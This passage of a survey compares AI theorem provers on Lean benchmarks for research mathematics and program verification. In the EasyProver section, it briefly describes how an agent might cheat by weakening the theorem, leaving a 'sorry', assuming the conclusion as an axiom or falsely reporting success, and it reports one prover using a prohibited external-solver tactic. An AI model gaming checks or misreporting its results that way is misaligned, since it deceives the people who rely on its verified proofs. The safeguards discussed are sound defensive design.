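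About 56% of the sample comes from projects that formalize a theorem or theory, and 22% from teaching materials. At the easy end, a gap in a teaching game requires a proof that a < c, given that a ≠ c and that c is the least upper bound of a set containing a. A gap near the hard end, in the project on Fermat's Last Theorem, comes with a contributor's note describing a fact about locally compact groups that someone must prove first.

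The self-correcting systems and the agent could try up to 16 times and received Lean's error messages after each failure. The agent could also search Mathlib.

| System | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | Up to 16 rounds with error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tactic `trivial` | 2.1% | | |
| A fixed list of tactics | 8.4% | | |
| Kimina-Prover, 8B | 1.8% | 7.7% | |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 2.7% | 11.3% | |
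| Qwen 3 | 5.0% | 8.1% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 13.2% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8% | 20.5% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0% | 20.5% | |
| Gemini 3 Flash, as an agent with search | | | 30.3% |
| All systems combined | | | 35.7% |

The list of tactics uses no language model. It includes `simp`, `linarith`, the general-purpose `grind`, and `exact?`, which searches Mathlib for a lemma that proves the goal. Kimina-Prover proved 7.7% of the goals with 32 attempts, and the tactics proved 8.4%. The difference is seven goals, which is too small to show that the prover is worse. The comparison also slightly favours the tactics, because `exact?` can search the current library while Kimina-Prover relies on what it learned from an older version. Even so, anyone working on these projects would have got as much from the free tactics that ship with Lean and Mathlib.

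Goedel-Prover-V2 beat the list and Qwen 3, an open-weight general model, but scored below every proprietary general model. It did relatively better on gaps from benchmark projects. These include 20 problems from miniF2F, where it may have had an advantage in both subject and format.

The format is unfamiliar to whole-proof models. In a half-finished proof, the goal may depend on facts established several lines earlier, and the answer must be a fragment that fits between the existing lines. SorryDB's checker also rejects new imports and separate auxiliary lemmas. It accepts an answer only if exactly one `sorry` disappears and the remaining goals are unchanged. Researchers could test how much the format matters by rewriting each gap as a standalone theorem, with all the available facts as hypotheses, and running the same provers on both versions.

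One example suggests that format isn't the whole problem. A project on Brownian motion has its own definition, `IsCadlag`, for functions that are continuous from the right and have a limit from the left. The gap is to show that if the paths of a random process X have this property, so do the squares of their norms. Gemini 3 Flash filled it using error messages but no search:

```lean
fun ω ↦ {
  right_continuous := fun t ↦
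    ((hX_cadlag ω).right_continuous t).norm.pow 2
  left_limit := fun t ↦
    let ⟨l, hl⟩ := (hX_cadlag ω).left_limit t
    ⟨‖l‖ ^ 2, hl.norm.pow 2⟩ }
```

The proof has two parts, one for each part of the definition. The first shows that ‖X‖² is right-continuous, because X is right-continuous and the norm and the square are continuous. The second shows that where X has left limit l, ‖X‖² has left limit ‖l‖².

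Goedel-Prover-V2 instead wrote an outline and left its intermediate steps as `sorry`. One step was that the new function is left-continuous, which is false in general. For example, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at time 1, and equals 1 there, satisfies `IsCadlag` but isn't left-continuous. The prover had apparently misread the local definition, and changing the format would not have made the plan work. The Gemini agent with search also failed here, because it kept searching for an existing lemma and finally cited one that doesn't exist.

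Search made the difference on another gap, about whether a function on a product space is integrable. The agent and the list of tactics both found suitable lemmas in Mathlib, while the models that wrote proofs without tools failed. Across all the goals, the tactics closed some that no language model did, and all the systems together solved 54 more than the best one alone. It therefore makes sense for a mathematician to run the tactics first and try several models on the remaining goals.

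Error messages helped more than additional independent attempts. Gemini 3 Flash solved 279 goals in up to 16 rounds with error messages and 205 in 32 separate attempts, at less than half the cost. Neither prover was tested with error messages, so the table doesn't show how much such feedback could reduce their deficit.

A perfect score may be impossible because 14 of the gaps come from a project that states the Millennium Prize Problems, most of which are unsolved. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating what share of ordinary project work a system could do.

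### Theorems new to Mathlib

Mathlib is itself a project that grows every day, and its newest theorems make a good test because older models can't have been trained on their proofs. Hu and colleagues included 50 theorems added since March 2024 in their test set. GPT-4o proved 14% of them without the surrounding file and 26% with it. The small fine-tuned models proved 22% without the file and 34% with it. The surrounding file thus added about 12 percentage points, even in the library most familiar to such models.

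*LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses 69 research-level theorems from changes that Mathlib's maintainers had accepted. Experts marked the existing lemmas that each proof needs. Finding these lemmas can be hard even for someone who knows the mathematics. One of the paper's examples is the theorem that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) can't be factored over the integers when p is prime. Textbooks usually prove it with a substitution and Eisenstein's criterion. In Lean, it is quicker to recognize the expression as a cyclotomic polynomial and cite Mathlib's theorem that these are irreducible, but the statement doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials.

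Their search system recovered 46% of the marked groups of lemmas within its first ten results. They then tested several search systems in the same proving loop on 50 of the Mathlib theorems and FATE-H. The main success rates they report are 20% with their own system, 16% with the next best and 4% with no search. These theorems use only library material, so a prover without search can fail on them because it doesn't find a lemma that is already in Mathlib.

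*MathlibLemma* includes a benchmark of 4,028 statements that language models proposed as routine lemmas missing from Mathlib. Each model tested had one attempt at each statement and up to two repairs. No model proved more than about 19% of the statements, including general models such as GPT-5.1 and provers such as Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and Kimina-Prover-72B. Together, the models proved 37%.

Some of the statements are false, but too few to explain the low scores. In an audit of statements that no model had proved, 78% were sound. If that sample is representative, about 86% of the whole benchmark is sound, and the best model proved about 22% of the sound statements. By comparison, the smaller 8B version of Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 59% of miniF2F in a single attempt. The lemmas are supposed to be facts that mathematicians use without comment, so mathematical depth is unlikely to explain the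 whole difference. Competition training is also an unlikely explanation, because general models did no better.

Testing provers on older library theorems is easier to scale, but the results are harder to interpret. *AIProver* (2026) describes a benchmark of about 18,800 theorems from Mathlib and CSLib, a computer science library. To put each theorem and its proof in a separate file, the developers had to trace everything both depend on. Both libraries are public, so contamination is a serious risk.

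### Dependence on earlier papers

*Seed-Prover 1.5* offers a reason why systems that excel at contests still contribute little to research. Contest problems are designed to be solvable without any particular research paper, whereas significant progress in mathematics usually combines ideas from many papers. ByteDance's researchers call this the "dependency issue". To overcome it, a system would have to find the relevant papers, build new proofs on them in natural language, and formalize both the papers and the new results.

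This account of what new research requires is plausible, but it can't fully explain the low scores in existing projects. By the time a theorem appears in RLMEval, people have chosen the sources, worked out the proof and put much of the earlier material into Lean. Even in easy mode and with the informal proof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B failed on 521 of the 613 theorems. Either the model could not use the material or it was not given enough of it because of the token limits, and neither problem involves searching the literature.

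The SorryDB results point the same way, since Gemini 3 Flash needed only error messages, and no new sources, to solve many more goals.

A milder version of the argument does have support. Provers do better when they are given intermediate results, as easy mode and miniCTX both show. Cao, Qiu and colleagues found the same in *Live Lean Triathlon* with a much stronger system, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. They gave it 20 theorems, mostly well-known results that nobody had yet formalized in Lean. It proved 8 from the bare statements and 14 when it also had either a list of intermediate lemmas in Lean or a detailed informal proof. It was faster and cost less with the Lean lemmas than with the informal proof.

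But DeepSeek V4 Pro, working much more slowly, eventually proved more of the theorems from bare statements than Claude did with the lemmas. Cao and colleagues had blocked internet access, so the model must have recalled the intermediate steps from its training or derived them itself. That may be feasible for famous theorems, whose proofs appear in many books. It would be much harder for a result that depends on a handful of recent papers, which is the case ByteDance's researchers have in mind.

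Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 15 research problems from a collection posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but its paper describes those 15 as relatively simple. The problems it failed to solve may depend on earlier papers or may just be harder, and this attempt doesn't show which.

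## Program-correctness lemmas

As in a research project, a prover verifying software has to reason about unfamiliar definitions, because every program defines its own functions. On three benchmarks of small Lean programs, the best competition-trained prover proved about 24% of the correctness theorems. On a fourth benchmark, half of it from industrial C code, the best score in Lean was 3%. But general models that wrote proofs in the same way did no better, and a much smaller model trained on programs reached 62% on the three benchmarks using a long search.

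### From a program to a theorem

A claim that a program is correct involves the program C, a precondition P that describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition Q that relates each input to the output. The theorem to prove is:

for every x, P(x) implies Q(x, C(x))

A correctness proof covers every input to a program, whereas testing checks only selected ones. Because Lean is also a programming language, the theorem can refer to the program itself.

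Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, use a function called `FindSingleNumber` as their main example. Its input is a list in which one number appears once and every other number appears twice, and it returns the number that appears once. For [2, 1, 3, 2, 3] the answer is 1. Here is a slightly simplified version of the program, without the precondition:

```lean
def filterlist (x : Int) : List Int → List Int
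  | [] => []
  | a :: rest =>
    if a = x then a :: filterlist x rest else filterlist x rest

def findUnique (whole : List Int) : List Int → Int
  | [] => 0
  | a :: rest =>
    if (filterlist a whole).length = 1 then a
    else findUnique whole rest

def FindSingleNumber (whole : List Int) : Int :=
  findUnique whole whole
```

`filterlist` keeps only the elements equal to x. `findUnique` returns the first element in the list for which `filterlist` keeps exactly one copy. The postcondition requires that the list is not empty, the result appears once, and every other element appears twice.

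A programmer would call this obvious, but the Lean proof that Li and colleagues print is over 130 lines long and has six auxiliary lemmas:

1. `length_filterlist_eq_count`: `filterlist` keeps as many elements as `List.count`, a standard library function, counts. The proof is by induction on the list.
2. `exists_count_eq_one`: some element appears exactly once. This follows from the precondition.
3. `findUnique_returns_length_one`: if the part of the list still to be searched contains an element that appears once, `findUnique` returns such an element. The proof is by induction on that part.
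4. `FindSingleNumber_result_characterization`: the program's result appears exactly once. This combines the three lemmas above.
5. `precond_unique_count_one`: two elements that each appear once must be equal. The proof needs two more inductions, one of them to show that a list with two different elements has length at least 2.
6. `count_eq_two_of_ne_of_count_eq_one`: every element other than the result appears twice.

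The lemma about `findUnique` is the hardest to think of. The theorem concerns a search through the whole list, but after one step the program is searching a shorter list while still counting copies in the original, so induction on the whole list would fail. With no hint from the theorem, the prover has to invent a more general statement about any remaining part of a fixed list.

### Three benchmarks of small programs

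In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 189 programs with specifications in Lean. They adapted 108 from exercises in Dafny, another language for verified programming, and 81 from students' work in a theorem-proving course. The median program has nine lines. The prover receives an English description, the program, the precondition and the postcondition.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee et al., 2025) presents 161 problems adapted from HumanEval, a well-known set of Python exercises. In the full benchmark, a model must write a specification that matches a hidden one, then write a program and prove it correct. On Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard*, older models such as Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 complete both stages for at most one problem.

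*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) specifies 77 classical algorithms with identical contracts in Lean, Dafny and Verus, a tool for Rust. The model must write both the program and whatever proof the language requires. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. The low Lean score can't be due to harder algorithms, since they are the same in all three. An automated solver supplies much of the proof in Dafny, whereas the model has to write it out in Lean, though Gemini may also know Dafny better.

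To test proving alone, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the missing programs for CLEVER and AlgoVeri and checked them by hand. Adding VERINA's own programs brought the total to 427 tasks. The provers received every definition they needed, but no lemmas about the programs' functions.

### How the mathematics provers did

Each system made 128 attempts per task. Li and colleagues give the best score in their paper and the other three on the project's website:

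| System | Tasks solved, out of 427 |
|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 21.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, the best general model | 18.5% |

Kimina-Prover-72B ranked below BFS-Prover-V2, but neither the paper's text nor the website gives its score. The general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Pro, had to write each proof in a single pass.

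Lin and colleagues report that Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 88.1% of the competition problems in miniF2F with 32 attempts, but it solves only 21.5% of these tasks with 128. It also solves only about 13% of PutnamBench, so program proofs are not unusually hard for it by that standard. The specialized provers kept a small lead over the best general model, solving about 13 to 23 more tasks. On SorryDB's open gaps, the order was reversed. If competition training had left provers especially bad at programs, we would expect the same reversal here.

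Ye and colleagues found a similar order on VERINA. With one attempt per task, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 11.2% and OpenAI's o3, the best general model, proved 4.9%. Both specialized provers initially scored 0% with the standard prompt because they did not return their answers in a format that the software could read, so the researchers had to switch to each prover's own prompt.

Lean's error messages raised the best score to 20.1% after 64 rounds of revision. The gain depended on the source of the task. OpenAI's o4-mini went from solving 8 to 24 of the 108 tasks adapted from Dafny, but only from 1 to 5 of the 81 harder tasks from students. The specialized provers generally did better than general models, but o4-mini gained more from revision on the students' tasks than the specialized provers did.

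### Proof obligations from real software

Engineers who verify C programs rarely state one theorem about the whole program. They annotate the code, and a tool turns it into many smaller proof obligations called verification conditions. For a loop, the engineer supplies an invariant, a statement that should hold before every pass. The tool then asks for proofs of three things:

- The invariant holds when the loop starts.
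- If it holds before a pass, it still holds afterwards.
- When the loop ends, the invariant implies what the rest of the program needs.

Other conditions rule out errors such as division by zero or access to invalid memory.

*Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (Xu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents NTP4VC, a benchmark of 600 verification conditions. Half come from small programs that involve tricky algorithms or data structures. The other half come from C code in real projects, including parts of the Linux kernel and the memory allocator of Contiki, an operating system for small devices. About 800 handwritten rules per language translate the conditions into Lean and two other proof assistants, Isabelle and Rocq. The prover receives one condition at a time, with the definitions and earlier lemmas it depends on.

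The researchers deliberately made the benchmark hard by deleting the hints that engineers had added to help automated solvers, then choosing mainly conditions that a combination of five solvers could no longer prove. That combination still proves 22% of the final set.

With eight attempts in Lean, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B proved 18 of the 600 conditions (3.0%) and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved 13 (2.2%). The general model DeepSeek-V3.1 proved 10 (1.7%). Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the benchmark doesn't show whether competition training helps or hurts.

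Older methods did better. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool passes a goal to several automated solvers and turns their answer into an Isabelle proof. On the Isabelle versions of the same conditions, it proved 18% at the first attempt. CoqHammer, a similar tool for Rocq, proved 5.7%. Xu and colleagues favoured conditions that such solvers fail to prove, which should have put both tools at a disadvantage. Together, the two tools proved 82 of the 300 conditions from C code but only 32 of the 300 from the algorithmic programs. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the solvers are optimized for industrial verification. They tested no comparable tool in Lean.

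The form of the statements may matter as much as their subject. A contest theorem fits on a few lines, whereas these machine-generated conditions are deeply nested and contain 583 basic terms on average. Goedel-Prover-V2 repeated itself in more than 64% of its Lean proofs, for example by copying one hypothesis after another under new names. Xu and colleagues also could not rule out that bugs in the translation made a few conditions unprovable.

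### Goedel-Code-Prover

Li and colleagues also trained their own prover for program correctness, the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Code-Prover. The team includes some of the people who built Goedel-Prover-V2. The prover splits the theorem into lemmas, splits the more complicated lemmas again, then tries to prove each one, using Lean's error messages to revise failed proofs.

A score guides the splitting. Let G be the goal and L₁, …, Lₖ the proposed lemmas, and let d count the operators in a statement, both logical ones such as "and" and "for all" and computational ones such as addition or a list function. Then:

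D = T · log(exp(d(L₁)/T) + … + exp(d(Lₖ)/T))

r = max(1 − D/d(G), 0)

S = r · v

D is a smoothed version of the largest d(Lᵢ), and the constant T controls the smoothing. The factor v is 1 if Lean accepts a proof of G from the lemmas and random testing finds no counterexample to any of them. Otherwise v is 0. The tester tries up to 1,000 random inputs for each lemma.

Li and colleagues describe splitting the theorem about `FindSingleNumber`, which has 18 operators, into two lemmas with 7 and 8. If T is 1, D is log(e⁷ + e⁸), or about 8.3, and the score is 1 − 8.3/18, or 0.54. A decomposition scores 0 if one of its lemmas restates the goal, so the system would reject a sketch like GPT-5's for the infinitude of the primes, whose last step was the theorem itself.

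GPT-5.2 translated about 5,000 programming exercises into Lean to make the training problems. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then produced 281,000 examples of decomposition and 151,000 examples of lemma proofs. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general model, on these examples and then used reinforcement learning, with S as the reward for decompositions.

Goedel-Code-Prover solved 68.8% of VERINA, 54.0% of CLEVER and 62.3% of AlgoVeri, or 62.0% overall. Its successful proofs average 14 auxiliary lemmas and 154 lines. The model learned from programming exercises, so these results provide little evidence of how far competition training generalizes. Li and colleagues removed training problems with the same title or description as a test problem, and further checks found no sign that test proofs had leaked into the training data.

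They also swapped parts of the system on VERINA:

| Model that proposes lemmas | Model that writes proofs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2-Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |
| None | GPT-OSS-120B | 20.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | 44.9% |

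The search accounts for most of the improvement. Two general models without special training rose from about 20% to 54% and 45% when they used it. However, the search also gives a model error messages and many more attempts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of decomposition. Reinforcement learning added only 2.7 points to the 66.1% of VERINA that the model already solved, and Li and colleagues did only one training run, so that gain could be due to chance.

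Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the computing budgets of Goedel-Code-Prover and the other provers. One run of their system can include 128 rounds of decomposition and 128 rounds of proof-writing for each of up to 32 lemmas, a total of 4,224 rounds, within a 30-minute limit. The system solved 68.8% of VERINA with 32 such runs per task and 29.1% with a single run. The other systems had 128 attempts. More attempts alone would not have closed the gap, since the scores of BFS-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 levelled off well before 1,024 attempts. But nobody has reported how those two would perform inside the same search.

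Some of the tasks are impossible, since random testing refuted 47 of the 427 theorems (23 in VERINA, 10 in CLEVER and 14 in AlgoVeri). Leaving them out would raise Goedel-Code-Prover's score to about 70% and BFS-Prover-V2's to about 27%, so the gap between them remains. In CLEVER and AlgoVeri, the errors may be in the programs GPT-5.2 wrote, but VERINA comes with its own programs, and at least two of its authors reviewed every task. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits CLEVER and includes corrections to it. In the audit's preliminary tests of proof-writing, agents built on Claude Code did best and specialized whole-proof models did much worse.

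### Three proposed reasons

Li and colleagues give three reasons why skill in mathematics doesn't carry over to programs. Their experiments provide only indirect evidence about these reasons, because none of the combinations in the table above includes a mathematics prover.

One reason is the lack of informal text to learn from. Textbooks and online forums are full of mathematical proofs in ordinary language, but, Li and colleagues argue, almost nothing describes how to prove that a program meets its specification. As a result, models propose lemmas that are false or no simpler than the goal. (Algorithm textbooks do prove algorithms correct, though usually for pseudocode and at a higher level.)

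The results count against a strong version of this argument. GPT-5.2-Pro, with no extra training, proposed lemmas that allowed Gemini 3 Flash to solve 54.4% of VERINA, and the specially trained model's lemmas raised that by only 3.8 points. Bad proposals are common. Even after training, 59% of Goedel-Code-Prover's decomposition steps on VERINA failed because Lean did not accept the proof of the goal from the lemmas. But we have no matching figure for mathematics, so we can't tell whether bad proposals are more common for programs.

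Useful lemmas may even be easier to recognize for programs than for mathematics. Li and colleagues applied the ratio r to 32 theorems that people had already split into lemmas. It was positive for 9 of the 14 theorems about program correctness and zero for all the others, including ten from Mathlib. A good lemma about a program is often visibly simpler than the goal, so a computer can recognize progress by counting operators. In mathematics, a useful lemma may look as complicated as the theorem.

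The researchers also point out that every program introduces new concepts. No library contains lemmas about `filterlist`, so the prover must establish everything about it from scratch. Their own proof only partly supports this, because once the lemma about `List.count` connects `filterlist` to the standard library, much of the remaining proof uses library facts about counting and filtering. The prover still had to find this connection, though, and Ye and colleagues found that models on VERINA often failed to identify or use relevant library lemmas. The models instead proved tedious intermediate steps that a person would leave to automation.

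None of the experiments varies the number of new definitions, so this explanation is untested. As with TaoBench, it is hard to separate the effect of unfamiliar definitions from that of missing lemmas. A fairly easy test would be to replace `filterlist` with the library's `List.filter` in both the program and the specification, and to make similar replacements in many other programs.

Li and colleagues' remaining reason is that proofs about programs need different tactics. Competition proofs often rely on algebraic tactics such as `linarith`, whereas proofs about lists and machine integers need induction, case analysis and general automation such as `grind`. The results fit this explanation. When the trained model replaced Gemini for proving the lemmas, the score rose from 54.4% to 59.2% with GPT-5.2-Pro's lemmas, and from 58.2% to 68.8% with the trained model's own. However, Gemini is not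 a competition-trained prover, and the trained model's training had also covered the required answer format. A more direct test would be to give Goedel-Prover-V2 the finished lemmas and count how many it proves.

The largest gain in the table comes from using provers within the search instead of having them write a whole proof at once. This gain isn't specific to programs, since a similar workflow accounted for much of Seed-Prover 1.5's score on PutnamBench. The mathematics provers may therefore do badly on programs largely because the proofs are long and need many lemmas, which also makes Putnam problems hard for them.

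### Turing machines and bitwise arithmetic

One test about computation favours a competition-trained prover. In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated theorems about small Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Each theorem states either that a particular machine eventually halts when started on a blank tape or that it runs forever. No algorithm can decide this for every machine, but for machines with up to four states, mathematicians know the most steps one can take before halting, called the Busy Beaver number. A program can therefore find the right answer by running the machine for one step more than that.

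The benchmark has 50 machines for each number of states from one to four:

| Model | Theorems proved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 115 (57.5%) |
| QwQ-32B | 98 (49.0%) |
| o3 | 68 (34.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55 (27.5%) |
| o4-mini | 54 (27.0%) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7B | 38 (19.0%) |
| Kimina-Prover Preview, 7B | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover, first version | 0 |
| Leanabell-Prover | 0 |

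DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, so the prover's 30-point lead is good evidence that training on Lean proofs can help with unfamiliar statements about computation. Its lead over QwQ-32B is weaker evidence, because QwQ-32B is a much smaller general model. The scores are for 16 attempts, but Zhang and colleagues ran the open models at temperature zero, which normally produces the same answer each time, so the OpenAI models probably benefited more from repeated attempts.

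The theorems have two of the features that supposedly cause mathematics provers to fail. Each machine is a new definition, and a proof that it runs forever usually needs induction on the number of steps. But some proofs are easy. In one that Zhang and colleagues print, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 assumes only that the machine is still running after n steps and concludes that it is still running after n + 1. That assumption doesn't describe the tape, so the argument appears to work only if the machine has no halting instruction. Harder cases require an invariant that describes which tapes and states can occur. For a machine that does halt, the proof is a finite calculation.

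The smaller provers' mistakes are more informative than their scores of zero. Kimina-Prover replaced `nth_cfg`, a name defined in the problem, with `nth_configuration`, which didn't exist. Goedel-Prover left out the Turing machine and stated a theorem about a sequence in which each term is one more than twice the previous term, a typical contest exercise. These are early or small models, and the larger DeepSeek prover used nonexistent names much less often.

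Zhang and colleagues' other family of problems mixes ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. A simple example is

x + y = (x ⊕ y) + 2(x ∧ y)

where ⊕ adds the bits without carrying and ∧ marks the places where a carry occurs. For 3 and 5, or 011 and 101 in binary, this gives 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. The generated equations are much longer and concern 32-bit numbers, like those in real software. Programmers use such expressions to disguise what their code does.

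DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B proved 12 of 100 linear equations when it had a library of suitable lemmas and none without it. It also failed on all 40 nonlinear ones. The general models did no better overall. With the lemmas, o4-mini proved 2 linear equations, and without them it proved 4. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B proved none. DeepSeek-Prover's 12 successes may overstate its ability. The rules prohibited tactics that call an external solver, but both successful proofs the paper discusses depend on `bv_decide`, which calls one. In one of them, the model copied out a series of lemmas but never used them.

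To see where proofs went wrong, Zhang and colleagues broke ten complete solutions into 356 single steps and asked models to choose the right lemma for each. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 succeeded on 258 steps (72%) and o4-mini on 352 (99%). If o4-mini's errors were independent, it should complete a 36-step proof about two times in three at that rate, yet it proved only 2 of the 100 equations with the same lemmas. The single-step test gives the model the next expression, so it only has to find the lemma that leads there, whereas in a full proof it also has to choose that expression.

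## Results when general models work as agents with Lean tools

Competition-trained provers solved at most 3% of the verification conditions in NTP4VC and about a quarter of the programs in VERINA. Agents built on general models have since resolved nearly all of both. It is unclear how much competition training contributed to the earlier low scores, because the agents also use newer models, more tools and far larger budgets.

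### How EasyProver works

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, describe EasyProver, an agent from Amazon Web Services. It runs on Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, with no further training. (Fable 5's original training may well have included Lean proofs and competition problems.) The system works like this:

1. It freezes the Lean file up to the end of the theorem's statement, so that only the proof can change. The task is to prove either the statement or its negation.
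2. The main agent works in a loop. It inspects goals, searches for useful lemmas, edits the proof and reads Lean's error messages.
3. It can start helper agents to try other strategies or prove auxiliary lemmas. Each helper has its own copy of the project and a fresh context, and it can start helpers of its own.
4. A helper returns a proof, a counterexample or a partial finding. The main agent can use this at its next turn, without waiting for the other helpers, to decide which approaches to continue.
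5. For a small goal, an agent can try many tactics in parallel and receive only the one that works.
6. A separate program, Lean Comparator, checks the finished file. It rejects any proof that contains `sorry` or uses an axiom outside a permitted list.

The separate contexts keep long searches manageable because the main agent receives only the proved lemma, even when a helper needs dozens of tool calls to prove it. The parallel trials save space in the same way. In one example, the successful tactic was about 30 tokens long, while all the trials together produced about 30,000 tokens of output. The hardest proofs took more than 300 helpers, with up to 64 able to run at once.

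The frozen statement and the final check guard against cheating. An agent that can edit files might weaken the theorem, leave a `sorry` in the proof or assume the conclusion as an axiom. Lean Comparator runs independently of the search, so an agent's false report of success does not affect the score.

### Proofs, refutations and unresolved cases

Ganguly and colleagues count a task as resolved if EasyProver proves the statement or its negation. The last column gives the best published score among DeepSeek-Prover-V2, Goedel-Prover-V2, Kimina-Prover and BFS-Prover-V2, counting only proofs. It leaves out stronger trained systems such as Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved 88% of PutnamBench.

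| Benchmark | EasyProver | Best of the four provers |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 669 of 672 proved (99.6%) | 13% |
| NTP4VC | 597 of 600 resolved (99.5%) | 3.0% |
| VERINA | 189 of 189 resolved (100%) | 24.3% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 of 77 resolved (100%) | 23.4% |
| CLEVER | 113 of 143 resolved (79.0%) | 25.5% |

On NTP4VC, EasyProver proved 588 conditions, refuted 9 and left 3 unresolved. The refutations confirm that a few conditions were unprovable, as the NTP4VC paper had suggested. The figure for CLEVER excludes 18 of the 161 tasks because they did not carry over to EasyProver's version of Lean.

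If the statements were the same as in earlier tests, EasyProver's 189 resolved tasks on VERINA must also include refutations, because random testing had already shown 23 of the statements to be false. Harmonic, another company, reported 183 resolved tasks on VERINA, including 160 proofs, which also leaves 23 refutations. EasyProver would then have proved at most 166 tasks, or 88%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 68.8% for Goedel-Code-Prover, the small model trained on programs.

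The NTP4VC result rules out faulty statements or hopelessly hard problems as the cause of most of the earlier failures. It doesn't show that competition training caused them, because general models had done no better when they too wrote whole proofs without tools. We also can't tell how much of EasyProver's success comes from its design, because Ganguly and colleagues did not run Fable 5 with Lean alone.

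Contamination is also possible, because the training cutoff of Fable 5 is not public and its training data may include solutions to the older Putnam problems. EasyProver proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition and all 6 from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Ganguly and colleagues cannot rule out that the training data included informal solutions to some of them. The team also ran the tests itself. Outsiders can recheck a finished Lean proof, which makes false successes unlikely but doesn't rule out contamination or correct for unequal budgets.

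### AEGIS

With the older benchmarks nearly solved, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one, AEGIS, from LeetCode programming exercises. A coding agent first solves each exercise in Rust, and Aeneas translates the program into Lean. The pipeline keeps the program if the Rust version passes its tests and the Lean version gives the same outputs. This left programs for 2,045 of the 2,356 exercises. Another agent then writes theorems about each program, and EasyProver tries to prove or refute them.

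The translated programs retain details that a mathematical description of an algorithm would leave out. This Rust loop fills a list with n copies of `false`:

```rust
while k < n {
    used.push(false);
    k += 1;
}
```

Aeneas turns one pass of the loop into the following Lean code, shown here without its type declarations:

```lean
if k < n then
  let used1 ← alloc.vec.Vec.push used false
  let k1 ← k + 1#usize
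  ok (cont (used1, k1))
else ok (done used)
```

The arrows mark steps that can fail. `push` fails if the list has reached its maximum length, and `k + 1` fails if the result is too large for a fixed-width machine integer. `cont` sends the new values to the next pass, and `done` ends the loop.

To prove that the loop finishes without failing, the prover needs an invariant, such as "k is at most n, and the list has exactly k elements". When another pass begins, k is less than n, so k + 1 is at most n and therefore fits in a machine integer. The new list has k + 1 elements, which is also within the limit. The prover must also show that the loop ends, which it does because n − k gets smaller with every pass.

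Assigning to a list element creates more work for the prover because Lean builds a new list for each change. The prover then has to show that the new list has the same length before it can use the old positions again.

Ganguly and colleagues sampled 2,000 of the 11,533 candidate theorems and gave EasyProver 30 minutes for each. It attempted 1,997, proved 1,054 (52.7% of the sample), refuted none and left 943 unresolved. The sample excluded theorems meant to be false and those that random testing had refuted. Some of the unresolved theorems may still be false, which would make EasyProver's success rate on the true ones higher.

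The proof rate was 84.1% for theorems about edge cases and 31.0% for explicit contracts. It also varied with the difficulty of the original exercise, from 66.7% for Easy to 37.6% for Hard. A different mix of theorems or a longer time limit could change the overall score substantially.

AEGIS can't yet tell us anything about competition-trained provers, because Ganguly and colleagues leave tests of other systems to future work.

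### A merge sort that EasyProver could not finish

The paper examines one unresolved theorem in detail. The theorem is about a standard merge sort program, which repeatedly merges neighbouring sorted runs of width 1, 2, 4 and so on. It states only that the program returns some result, without failing or running forever, for any list of 1 to 50,000 numbers. The result doesn't have to be sorted.

One obligation concerns the end of the second run, which the program calculates as left + 2 × width, or as the list's length n if that sum is beyond the end of the list. The sum must fit in a machine integer before the program makes that comparison. It does, because left and width are both less than n, so the sum is below 150,000. But to use this argument in Lean, the prover must first show that left and width are less than n on every pass of the loops involved.

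The translation has eight loops. The prover must show that each reading position stays inside its run, that the writing position stays inside the temporary list, that both lists keep their length, and that the outer loop ends because the width keeps doubling. None of these facts is deep, but they depend on one another, so an error in one invariant can break the proof of the next loop.

EasyProver did complete similar proofs. One program sorts the even and odd positions of a list separately, and the theorem to prove is only that the output is as long as the input. The proof still added 307 lines, because the output exists only if all six loops finish without failing. The longest proof in the sample is 1,167 lines and compares two runs of the same program on related inputs. Its main theorem is only the last 38 lines, and most of the rest deals with machine integers, lists and loops. We can't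 tell how many of the 943 unresolved theorems failed for the same reasons as merge sort.

### Claude Sonnet 4 with and without tools

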